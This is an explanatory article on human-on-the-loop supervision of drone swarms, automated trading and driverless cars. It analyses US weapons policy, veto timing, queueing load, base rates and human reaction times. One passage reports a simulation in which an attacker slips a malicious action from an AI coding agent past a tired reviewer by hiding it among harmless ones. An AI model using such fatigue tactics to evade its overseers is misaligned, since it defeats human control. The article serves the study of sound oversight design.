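# Human-on-the-loop supervision when there is no time for a veto: drone swarms, automated trading and the limits of monitoring

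## What a human on the loop is supposed to do

In human-on-the-loop supervision, a machine chooses and carries out its own actions while a person watches and may stop it. Armed forces rely on it in missile defence, and some military planners want to extend it to large groups of drones. Trading firms also rely on it, usually without using the name, when staff monitor software that buys and sells securities. The arrangement appeals because the machine works at its own speed while a person remains answerable for what it does. It only makes sense if the person can step in before the harm happens. When actions take fractions of a second or arrive by the hundred, the rules may still allow a person to step in even though nobody is able to.

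### In, on and out of the loop

The loop in these phrases is the cycle of taking in information, deciding and acting. Suppose an email program writes replies to incoming messages. If it shows each draft and sends nothing until its owner clicks "send", the owner is *in the loop*. If it shows the draft, counts down ten seconds and sends it unless the owner clicks "cancel", the owner is *on the loop*. If it sends replies without showing them, so that the owner learns of them afterwards or never, the owner is *out of the loop*.

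In practice, a system with a human in the loop waits when the person does nothing, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead. If an owner steps away, the mail is held in the first case and all goes through in the second.

Ten seconds is a reasonable time to review one short reply, but if forty drafts appear together, it leaves a quarter of a second for each. The cancel button still works, but the owner now has only a *formal veto*. A veto is a supervisor's decision to stop a particular action before it takes effect. It is formal when it exists in the rules or on the screen but nobody can use it in time or with an understanding of the action.

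### Where the terms come from

In a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ranked ways of dividing work between a person and a computer on a ten-level scale. At level five, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it picks an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it. At level seven, it does the whole job and reports afterwards. The original idea of what was later called being on the loop therefore included ample time to intervene. When Sheridan revised the scale in 2000 with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, level six gave the person only a restricted time to veto.

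The loop vocabulary spread through military writing. In a 2009 plan for its unmanned aircraft, the US Air Force expected people to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Human Rights Watch, the campaigning organisation, brought the three-way division into public debate in November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, its report against "killer robots". The report also covered the formal veto, without using that term. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was nominally on the loop but supervised it so little that they were effectively out of the loop.

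### The Pentagon's class of supervised weapons

The US military's own rule, Directive 3000.09, dates from the same month and does not use these terms. Before the directive's latest revision, the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in US defence policy. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition either.

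The January 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* classifies weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. *Operator-supervised* weapons are autonomous weapons that must be designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements", even when the weapon malfunctions, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised ones with a human on the loop.

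American policy thus still classes a supervised weapon as autonomous, and the standard it has to meet concerns damage. On its face, the definition does not require the builder to make every shot stoppable. A weapon might meet it if the operator can stop the firing after one wrong shot, provided the damage from that shot counts as acceptable.

The class matters because some operator-supervised weapons are exempt from senior review. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and from a similar panel before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons can skip this review if they fire only at equipment and defend a staffed base or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which leave the defenders very little time or send more threats at once than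 they can deal with one by one. A supervisor's presence therefore helps a weapon qualify for the exemption in the conditions where the supervisor has the least chance of judging individual shots.

There are other reasons for the exemption. The weapon defends one place, it aims at objects such as incoming missiles, and the people it protects may die if it waits. Those conditions might justify the lighter review by themselves, though it is disputed whether limits that people set beforehand count as human control. They are a different safeguard from a person who can refuse a particular shot, and anyone judging such a system should ask which of the two justifies the exemption.

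Most of this was already in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which called these weapons "human-supervised" and barred them from selecting people as targets. The 2023 text changed the name and replaced that bar with a restriction to materiel targets. It also added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, whether or not the attack is fast or massed. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new text revised the old policy but did not radically change it.

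The directive may have been revised again since 2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the White House issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026 that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. Just Security still described the update as pending in July, so a designer who has to comply should check for a newer version before relying on the 2023 wording.

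The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June 2026 that would require weapons to allow for human supervision, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would need methods for intervention or termination, a fail-safe that enables manual control, and adequate monitoring data for controllers. The draft would also require the military to keep records of how its systems select targets and to set up a repository of failures and near misses. The repository would be valuable because near misses could show whether supervisors manage to intervene.

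A weapon's label does not show how its crew uses it. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which is a human in the loop. Just Security interprets this as a military choosing to use less autonomy than the hardware offers. Under pressure, a military can also choose to use more autonomy without changing the machine.

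Approval can also become outdated. In another of Just Security's examples, a brigade launches a swarm at a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm hunts them one by one, it is unclear whether the commander's approval still applies. A person was in the loop at launch, but whether anyone is still on the loop by then depends on what that person can see and stop.

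### Three different powers to intervene

"The operator can stop it" may refer to any of three powers. The owner of the email program can cancel one reply, switch the program off, or edit its instructions for tomorrow's replies. A weapon's supervisor can call off one engagement, shut the weapon down, or, before the next attack, redraw the area in which it may fire. A trading desk can cancel one order, halt all of the firm's automated orders, or lower the amount the software may risk in the next session.

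Vetoing a single action is the most precise of these powers and requires the fastest reaction, because the supervisor has to pick out the bad action from the good ones while it is still pending.

To halt the whole system, a supervisor only has to notice that something is wrong, not work out which actions are bad. A control that halts the system at once, whether a person or a preset condition triggers it, is called a *kill switch*. It stops the good actions along with the bad. A crew that shuts off its missile defence during an attack loses its protection, so a supervisor who is only fairly sure of a fault has a strong reason to wait. Halting also does not undo what the system has already done. A missile in the air keeps flying, and a completed trade remains on the books.

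The supervisor has the most time to think when changing the orders for the next round. But the change comes too late to affect the event that prompted it, and it requires a pause between rounds.

Directive 3000.09 touches on all three without separating them. Operators must be able to terminate engagements and must have clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". Before fielding, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A manufacturer could meet the last two requirements and still build a weapon whose individual shots nobody can stop. The separation is also useful to designers, because a person who is far too slow to veto single actions may have ample time to halt or redirect the system.

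### What a usable veto needs

For a veto to be more than formal, five conditions have to hold together.

| The supervisor needs | How it goes missing | Nearest requirement in the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Visible information about the action before it happens | The screen lists only finished actions, or shows the machine's health and not its plans | "Transparent feedback on system status" |
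| Time to notice, decide and respond | The machine acts too soon, or too many actions are pending at once | No minimum; operators must be able to intervene before damage becomes unacceptable |
| Understanding of whether this action is a mistake | The display gives a label such as "hostile" and none of the evidence behind it | An interface that trained operators readily understand; technology that relevant personnel can explain |
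| Authority to stop it without asking first | The supervisor has to ring a superior, or expects punishment for a wrong stop | Nothing specific; doctrine, training and rules of engagement have to settle it |
| A stop that works | The radio link is down, or the action is past recall | The ability to terminate engagements and deactivate functions |

The entry on information misses the difference between system status and intended action. A supervisor may have perfect feedback on status (all sensors working, weapon armed, four missiles left) and no idea what the weapon is about to shoot at. A veto requires more than status feedback, because the supervisor must see the intended action.

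The rules give less attention to time than to the other conditions. The directive does not state how many seconds an operator must have, and the items that the Arms Control Association lists from the Senate draft do not include a minimum either. A single figure for all weapons would make no sense, but the rules could at least require builders to state one for each system. This figure would be the length of the *veto window*, the time from when a supervisor can first see an intended action until nobody can stop it any more. The supervisor also needs time within that window to read any evidence that would help them judge the action.

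A working stop command is hardest to guarantee where autonomy is most attractive. Today's drones depend on a continuous radio link, and CSIS argues for more autonomy partly because jamming, terrain or distance can cut that link and leave the drone useless. An autonomous drone can keep fighting without the link, but the supervisor needs the same link to order it to stop, so nobody can call it back until the link returns. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, came close to this. Just Security reports that operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but that each drone could adjust its flight path after losing the signal and detonate by itself on impact.

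### Drone swarms and high-frequency trading

A drone swarm is a group of many drones that coordinate with each other and take orders as a group, so one person can direct all of them at once. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small attack drone takes a crew of three to six people. Swarms are appealing because software that assigns tasks to hundreds or thousands of drones would remove most of that labour, but it would also remove most of the people who now look at each target.

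In high-frequency trading, computers send, change and cancel orders on financial markets within thousandths or millionths of a second, often to earn a tiny margin on each of many trades. People write the strategy, set the limits and watch the results, but they do not see each order before it reaches the exchange.

In both drone swarms and automated trading, one supervisor faces a high *event density*, meaning a large number of actions per unit of time that somebody would have to judge. In trading, each action is also over before a person could react to it. The two fields otherwise share little. A wrong trade costs money, while a wrong strike can kill, and an enemy tries to jam the swarm, while a trading firm's link to its own machines is normally reliable. In either field, whoever gives the supervisor a cancel button has to show how many of these actions a person could judge within the veto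 window.

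## How to calculate whether a veto can arrive in time

### A single action

The simplest case has one pending action and one supervisor who is already watching the screen. A veto arrives in time if

time to notice + time to judge + time to act + signal delay + machine stopping time ≤ veto window

Say a drone displays its target ten seconds before it fires. The supervisor takes two seconds to notice, five to judge the target and one to press the button. The command needs half a second to reach the drone, which needs another half-second to abort. That makes nine seconds, so the veto works with one second to spare. (These are illustrative figures; how long people really take depends heavily on the task.)

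Any delay in getting information to the supervisor has already shortened the veto window, which in this sum closes when the action becomes irreversible. Engineers may instead quote the last moment a stop command can reach the machine and still work. That figure already allows for the stopping time, so a designer who uses it should leave stopping time out of the sum.

Signal delays can differ a lot by direction, and the worst case can be much longer than the average. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies about the delay between their driverless vehicles and the remote staff who advise them. Average one-way delays ran from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Motional's information took 300 milliseconds to reach the staff and 80 to get back to the vehicle. May Mobility reported an average of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a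 worst case of 500. Delays like these hardly matter in a ten-second window, but Motional's 380-millisecond round trip would take more than a third of a one-second window.

The window for a veto may change from moment to moment. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes an automated car that keeps recalculating its "last safe intervention time", which is how much longer it can follow its planned path before it has to make an emergency manoeuvre. The value is zero if no manoeuvre would remove the danger. In that design the car itself intervenes, but the designer of a supervised system could log the same quantity and see how often it drops below the time a person needs.

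The human times all vary, and using averages can make a bad design look sound. To account for this, analysts using a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimate a range of values, with a probability for each, for both the time a task requires and the time available. They then calculate the chance that the task takes too long.

In one worked example from the NRC, a worker has 60 seconds to escape a leak of toxic uranium hexafluoride. In a small room, the analysts estimated that escape takes 31 seconds on average: 5.5 to detect the leak, 3.5 to understand it, 8.5 to decide to leave and 13.5 to get out. With a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10.5 seconds, the chance of being too late is about 0.3%. In a large room, the longer distance to the door raises the average to 50 seconds and the standard deviation to 16. The average worker still has ten seconds to spare,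 but the chance of being too late is about 27%. The time limit would have to be about 87 seconds to reduce that chance to 1%.

The analysts estimated these times rather than measuring them, and they assumed a symmetrical bell curve because they had no good basis for another shape. Real response times often have a long tail of slow cases, so the 0.3% in particular could be too low. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) warns that any single figure for the time required can hide differences between crews and conditions, even the 95th percentile, which might look like a cautious choice.

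A person who has enough time may still decide wrongly. The NRC estimates that chance separately and combines the two:

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − chance of error) × (1 − chance of being late)

For the large room, a 17% chance of error and a 27% chance of being late give a 39% chance of failure. Most of the 17% comes from workers who would stay to finish what they were doing. The method treats time pressure as a cause of error rather than lateness, so telling supervisors to hurry may only lead them to make mistaken vetoes instead of late ones.

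### A stream of actions

When actions keep coming, the supervisor's time limits how many can be judged. If L actions arrive per second and each takes s seconds to judge, the supervisor's load is L × s. One action every ten seconds (L = 0.1) and five seconds per judgement give a load of 0.5, so the supervisor is busy half the time. At one action every two seconds, the load is 2.5, which is more than one person can handle.

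With a load above 1, the supervisor can examine at most 1/(L × s) of the actions. At a load of 2.5, that is 40%, and a longer veto window does not raise it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal to cap the hours that an institution's reviewers spend on AI output, points out that if demand keeps growing while review time stays fixed, the share reviewed has to fall at the same rate. Once a supervisor is fully occupied, doubling the number of drones halves the share of actions examined. The fan-out formula, which estimates how many robots one operator can look after, starts from a similar limit.

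A load below 1 does not mean that every veto can arrive in time. Some actions appear while the supervisor is still busy with an earlier one, and their windows run down as they wait. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much this matters. If actions arrive at random, judging times vary at random and the supervisor takes actions in order of arrival, the chance of finishing a judgement within T seconds of the action's appearance is

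1 − e^(−(1/s − L)T)

where e is about 2.718. The term 1/s is the number of actions the supervisor could judge per second without a break, so 1/s − L is the spare capacity. For this formula, s should include noticing the action and pressing the button, and T is the veto window minus the signal delay and the machine's stopping time. With s = 5 and T = 10, the results are:

| Actions arrive | L | Load | Average time until the supervisor finishes | Finished within 10 seconds |
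|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 50 seconds | 0.02 | 0.1 | 5.6 seconds | 83% |
| Every 10 seconds | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 seconds | 63% |
| Every 5.6 seconds | 0.18 | 0.9 | 50 seconds | 18% |
| Every 5 seconds or faster | 0.2 or more | 1 or more | Keeps growing | No stable figure |

A supervisor who is idle half the time would thus be too late for more than a third of the actions. Even if actions were so rare that no queue formed, only 86% of judgements would finish in time, because the rest would take more than twice the average.

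A designer can also use the formula to find the highest workable arrival rate. To finish 95% of judgements in time, L can be at most about 1/s − 3/T. With s = 5 and T = 10 the result is negative, so no arrival rate is low enough. Lengthening T to 60 seconds would allow one action about every seven seconds. Cutting the judging time to two seconds and keeping T at ten would allow one every five seconds.

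### Where the queue formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that the supervisor never looks away, always works at the same pace, and finishes judging actions whose windows have already closed. A display that removes expired actions would save the effort of judging them and improve the figures somewhat.

Its judging times follow an exponential distribution, in which many judgements are very short and a few are very long. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021), a study of remote supervisors for driverless cars, uses the same distribution but concedes that it can be unrealistic, since a task rarely takes no time at all. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model people who review AI-generated work and use a more general result for the average wait before a judgement begins:

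average wait = load/(1 − load) × (1 + c²)/2 × s

Here c² measures how uneven the judging times are. It is 0 if they are all the same and 1 for the exponential distribution. At a load of 0.9 and five seconds per judgement, the average wait is 45 seconds with exponential times and 22.5 seconds with identical ones. Making judging times more uniform can therefore halve the average wait, but at that load it is still longer than a ten-second window. The multiplier load/(1 − load) is 1 at a load of 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99.

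Bursts can do far more damage. Suppose that 30 actions arrive together once an hour. Averaged over the hour, the load is only 4%, and the queue formula gives an 85% chance of finishing in time. But a supervisor who takes exactly five seconds per judgement finishes only two within ten seconds, and the other 28 actions go ahead. For milder irregularity, Bartolucci and Vivo point to an approximation by the mathematician John Kingman, which replaces the 1 in (1 + c²) with a similar measure for the arrivals. If that measure is 4 and judging times are exponentially distributed, the average wait is two and a half times as long as when the measure is 1.

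The queue formula assumes that each action arrives independently of the others, but a shared cause can set off many at once. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some responses came late enough to add to the traffic jams, and Waymo temporarily paused its service. Waymo (2026) put its staffing in February at about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, which may be plenty on a normal day but too few during a spike.

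These staff were in the loop for the crossings in question, so cars waited when questions backed up. If the staff had been on the loop instead, the cars would have crossed without review during the backlog. To fix this, Waymo chose to give its cars more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively, which should reduce how many questions reach a person.

Adding supervisors helps more than one might expect, provided that any of them can handle any case. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* treats every case that no supervisor can take immediately as dangerous, which is sensible when the window is too short for waiting. On its assumptions, one supervisor with a load of 0.5 misses a third of the cases. Ten supervisors who share ten times as many cases miss about 2%, because all ten are unlikely to be busy at once. However, an event such as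 a citywide power cut can occupy all of them at the same time.

People also change how they work when they are busy. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) describes models in which an operator's time per task depends on how busy the operator has been. In one model, the best policy is to give an idle operator a new task only if that measure of busyness is below a threshold. A machine that acts after a ten-second countdown cannot follow this policy unless it waits for the operator, which would put the human back in the loop.

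If the work keeps coming, the supervisor can save time by checking less of it. Bartolucci and Vivo show that even an attentive supervisor may rationally choose to do this, because every minute spent on one item delays all the others. In one of their numerical examples, risky items become more common and the queue gets longer, so the reviewer raises the threshold for checking an item from an 11% chance of error to 33%.

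*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer in advance. When demand exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. This seems like the minimum for a human on the loop, because otherwise actions beyond the reviewer's capacity go ahead unreviewed.

### When errors are rare

Even a fairly accurate supervisor who judges every action in time can issue mostly mistaken vetoes if the machine is usually right. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are wrong, and that the supervisor catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly stops 2% of the good ones. The supervisor then issues 8 correct vetoes and about 200 mistaken ones, so only one veto in 26 is right.

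The general formula is Bayes' rule. If b is the share of actions that are wrong, c the share of wrong actions that the supervisor catches and f the share of good actions that the supervisor stops, then

share of vetoes that are right = b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses the same rule to work out how many of the people a surveillance system flags are real targets. In computer security, Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that intrusion detection needs a very low false-alarm rate because intrusions are so rare among normal events. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still gave false alarms on around one in a hundred harmless events, with rare exceptions at one in a thousand. For half of the vetoes in the example to be right, the supervisor could stop at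 most about one good action in 1,250.

With these numbers, a supervisor has several reasons to stop using the veto. Almost every veto is a mistake, and someone has to deal with the consequences. If a correct veto prevents less than 25 times the damage that a mistaken one causes, the supervisor does more harm than good. An employer who counts correct decisions would prefer a supervisor who never intervenes, because that supervisor is right about 99.9% of the actions, compared with about 98% for the one who catches eight errors. Judging all 10,000 actions at five seconds each also takes about 14 hours.

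Lateness reduces the benefit further. If the supervisor finishes only 63% of judgements in time, as in the middle row of the table, the expected number of correct vetoes falls from eight to five. It would fall further if errors were more common in busy periods than in quiet ones.

One remedy is to show the supervisor fewer actions. If software picks out the 500 most suspicious of the 10,000, and these include nine of the ten errors, a supervisor with the same skill now makes about seven correct vetoes and ten mistaken ones while reviewing a twentieth as many actions. However, nobody reviews the tenth error. The estimate is a little optimistic, since good actions that look suspicious are probably harder to clear.

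Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a filter of this kind for an AI coding agent, with a reviewer who approves or rejects the actions the filter sends. The reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then became less reliable with each one. When the filter sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of actions. With an overcautious filter, an attacker who tired the reviewer by hiding a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time.

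The simulation shows that sending more actions to a reviewer can make a system less safe if reviewers tire roughly as assumed. No people took part, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue. About two-thirds of the actions in the test were dangerous, so it does not show how people cope with rare errors.

### Stopping the whole system

When a supervisor halts the whole system instead of vetoing single actions, the damage depends on how quickly the halt comes:

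harm before the stop = harm per second × time to stop

The time to stop runs from the first visible sign of a fault until the system has stopped acting. Any harm done before the fault becomes visible is in addition to the harm done during this time.

If a trading program sends 20 orders per second, and a fault makes one order in ten wrong at a loss of $100 each, the firm loses $200 per second. If the supervisor halts the program after one minute, the loss is $12,000. If the fault would otherwise have lasted ten minutes and cost $120,000, the halt saves $108,000. If the supervisor instead tries to veto the bad orders one by one, taking five seconds per judgement, 100 orders arrive during each judgement, so the supervisor can check at most 1% of them. Even if the supervisor catches 80% of the bad orders checked, the vetoes save less than $1,000 over the ten minutes.

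The fault is also easier to recognise than a single bad order. If one order in a thousand were normally wrong, ten seconds of trading would contain 200 orders and usually no wrong ones. During the fault, about 20 of those 200 are wrong. A supervisor who could not be sure about any one order might well notice that. Halting the system is much less useful against isolated errors, like the ten scattered among 10,000 actions, because each is over before a pattern appears.

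The firm also loses its profit on the good orders. If each of the 18 good orders per second earns $1 and restarting the program takes half an hour, the halt costs $32,400, which is still well worth paying. At $4 per order, the halt would cost about $130,000, more than it saves.

The supervisor also has to decide without knowing whether the fault is real. If each good order is worth $1, halting saves money on average once the chance of a real fault exceeds about one in three. Waiting for certainty costs $200 per second if the fault is real. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital kept sending faulty orders for about 45 minutes.

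People tend to avoid emergency stops because they interrupt work and restarting is slow, according to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026). It proposes an additional button that pauses the system briefly and then lets it resume by itself. In the trading example, a two-minute pause on a false alarm would cost $2,400, which the real fault would lose in 12 seconds. A supervisor could therefore press the button on suspicion alone. If the fault is real, though, two minutes may not be enough to find it, and a program that resumes by itself will go back to losing money. For systems that can do serious damage, requiring a person to confirm the restart would be safer.

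### What to measure

For a rough first check, orders of magnitude will do. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) suggests asking whether a system takes minutes, hours or days to have a significant effect, how well people can see its internal state, how much time they spend monitoring it and how easily they can correct a failure. If the answer to the first question is "seconds", the designer needs actual figures:

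- The veto window, including its shortest values and not only its average.
- The time supervisors take to notice, judge and act, as a full distribution from timed exercises on the real display.
- The signal delay in each direction and the machine's stopping time, both under bad conditions.
- The event density at the busiest moments, counted over periods no longer than the veto window.
- The share of actions that are wrong, the share of those that supervisors catch and the share of good actions that they stop. Waiting for enough real errors could take years, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known errors among the actions under review.
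- The harm per second during a plausible fault, the time to stop, and the full cost of a halt, including the restart.

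## How long people take to notice, decide and act

The usual figure for human reaction time, about a quarter of a second, comes from experiments in which people press a button when they see an expected signal. A supervisor who has to find out whether a machine is making a mistake usually needs several seconds, and sometimes more than half a minute.

### Pressing a button on an expected signal

In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested 1,469 New Zealanders aged 18 to 65. A bull's-eye flashed on a screen every one to two seconds, and the participants pressed a mouse button as fast as they could. They took 231 milliseconds on average, including about 18 milliseconds of delay from the monitor and mouse. Age made little difference, adding about half a millisecond per year. One person's times typically varied by about 40 milliseconds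 from press to press.

The participants knew what would appear and roughly when, and the right response was always to press the button. A supervisor has to leave the button alone most of the time and recognize when to press it. The researchers also counted any response slower than one second as a miss, so the experiment did not record how long the slowest responses took. About 3% of the signals were counted as misses.

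The quarter-second figure is still useful as a lower limit on response time. If a veto window is shorter than that, as in much of automated trading, training cannot make the veto usable.

### Choosing between responses

Reaction times more than double when people have to tell signals apart. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports a test in which nearly the same group of volunteers pressed one button for a blue P and another for a blue F, an orange P or an orange F. They took 550 milliseconds on average, and a single person's times varied by about 160. They pressed the wrong button 6.5% of the time and gave no answer within 1.25 seconds another 2.7% of the time. They took about 50 milliseconds longer to reject a letter that shared its colour or shape with the blue P than one that shared neither.

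The psychologist W. E. Hick studied in 1952 how the time grows with the number of options. Hick connected ten lamps to ten keys, and participants pressed the key that belonged to whichever lamp lit up. *Hick's law*, which came out of this work, is

reaction time = a + b × log₂(n)

where n is the number of equally likely options, a is the time for everything except choosing, and b is the extra time per *bit*. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options, and each doubling of the options adds another. Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?*, put b at about 200 milliseconds for Hick's task. Two lamps amount to one bit and eight lamps to three, so if a person takes 0.4 seconds with two lamps, the law predicts 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8 seconds with eight.

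The law holds for simple tasks with about one to four bits of uncertainty, or two to sixteen equally likely options. Practice and well-matched controls weaken the effect. In one experiment, two months of practice cut b from 73 to 23 milliseconds. When people simply read a number aloud, extra options add almost no time.

A supervisor with a veto can only stop the action or let it continue, so under Hick's law the choice should take at most about 0.2 seconds. But a lamp showed Hick's participants which key to press, whereas a supervisor has to work out the right choice from evidence. Removing buttons from a veto screen can therefore save only tenths of a second. Liu and colleagues advise interface designers to study how people search a screen and reach decisions instead of relying on Hick's law.

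When the options are not equally likely, the law uses their average uncertainty, which is tiny if one of them is rare. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, the average is about 0.01 bits, or 2 milliseconds, and it almost entirely reflects the 999 good actions. For the same reason, a log showing that supervisors decide quickly on average is almost no evidence of how long they take over a bad action.

### What hurrying costs

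People can usually decide faster if they accept more mistakes. In *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, Heitz (2014) describes this as one of the most widespread effects in the study of behaviour, found in insects, rodents and primates.

People can meet a deadline without making a sound decision. *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* re-analysed an experiment in which people had 1.5 seconds to judge a direction of motion. They missed only about 0.5% of deadlines, but the answers they gave right at the deadline were no better than chance. A test that recorded only whether a supervisor responded in time would have given these people a nearly perfect score.

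In *Decisions are expedited through multiple neural adjustments spanning the sensorimotor hierarchy*, people compared the contrast of images. When the experimenters stressed speed, the fastest answers were especially inaccurate. Accuracy also fell steadily for answers that took longer than about 0.6 seconds, which the researchers attribute to a growing sense of urgency.

Judgements that require reasoning take much longer. In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024) taught people how three things affect one another, such as interest rates, trade deficits and retirement savings. The participants then estimated how likely one of them was, given what they knew about the other two. Average response times in earlier experiments of this type ranged from 5.5 to 23 seconds. In this experiment, participants had 6, 9 or 20 seconds. Their estimates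 were off by an average of 12.6 percentage points with the 20-second deadline and 14.5 with the 6-second deadline. Always answering "50%" would have given an average error of 18 points, so shortening the deadline from 20 seconds to 6 removed about a third of the participants' advantage over that strategy. These figures exclude 15 of the 41 participants, who did worse than if they had always answered "50%".

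With six seconds, people's estimates were also more non-committal, closer to 50%. If a human-on-the-loop supervisor is similarly undecided when time runs out, the machine goes ahead.

Without a tight deadline, people may take half a minute over a single item. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged whether texts were true and whether an AI had written them. Half of the judgements took more than 34 seconds, and 17% took a minute or more. The slower half were right about truth 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the faster half. This does not prove that extra time helped, since careful people may be both slower and more accurate.

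Even a supervisor who never gets distracted will sometimes take a long time to find an error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model of how people check AI output, uses a rule from wartime search theory that if a person keeps looking with no clue where the error is, the chance that they still haven't found it falls exponentially. Suppose a supervisor has an even chance of finding an error within ten seconds. The chance of still not having found it is 25% after 20 seconds, 10% after 33 and 1% after 66. If the action is fine, there is no error to find, and the supervisor has to decide when to stop looking.

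### Taking back control of a car

Researchers have studied automated cars more than almost any other case of a person stepping in for a machine. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself until it meets a situation it cannot handle, then signals the driver to take over. The *takeover time* runs from that signal, or from the hazard if there is no signal, until the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button to take control.

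Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.7 seconds, with averages ranging from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds across conditions. In one study, people who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. The 19.8-second average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so takeover time partly reflects how much time the car gives them.

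Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times are typically skewed, with a long tail of slow drivers. In one experiment they cite, young drivers who had been reading took 3.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If those times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for skewed data, one driver in twenty would need at least seven seconds, nearly twice the average.

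Another reason the published averages are probably too low is that they exclude drivers who never responded, an omission Zhang and colleagues point out. Anyone who times supervisors should count non-responses as failures.

Some of the studies found that drivers under time pressure took over quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. More warning helps up to a point, but Liang and colleagues say that drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm.

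Nearly all of the studies in the meta-analysis used simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of only 1.1 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers. Those drivers may have been watching more closely or facing simpler problems, so the shorter average does not prove that people need less time on real roads.

### Stopping a robot without an alarm

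A takeover request tells the driver that something needs attention, but a supervisor with a veto may get no such signal. In the everyday driving studied in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), many drivers likewise step in without a request from the car, so there is no starting point for timing them. The researchers instead measured from the moment the automation switched off, which leaves out the time drivers took to notice the problem.

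*Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment much closer to a veto. In it, 33 participants told a robot to put an object on a plate, for example the purple can on the red plate, and were asked to say "stop" if it did something else. When the robot went for the wrong object, they stopped it an average of 5.5 seconds after it began the task (standard deviation 2.8 seconds). This overstates their reaction time, because part of it passed before the mistake was visible.

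The test was easy in other ways. Participants watched one robot do one task, and they knew what it should do because they had given the order themselves. The robot made a mistake in two out of three trials, so they had good reason to pay attention. A supervisor of a reliable system has to spot a rare error, possibly in a plan somebody else made, and may not be watching closely when it happens.

### NASA's test with one, three and five aircraft

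In the NASA simulation reported in *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018), 15 pilots each controlled one, three and five large drones in 40-minute sessions. Pilots got an alert when another aircraft was on course to come too close. A "corrective" alert came about 55 seconds before the aircraft would get too close and required the pilot to ask air traffic control before turning. A "warning" came about 25 seconds before and meant the pilot should turn immediately.

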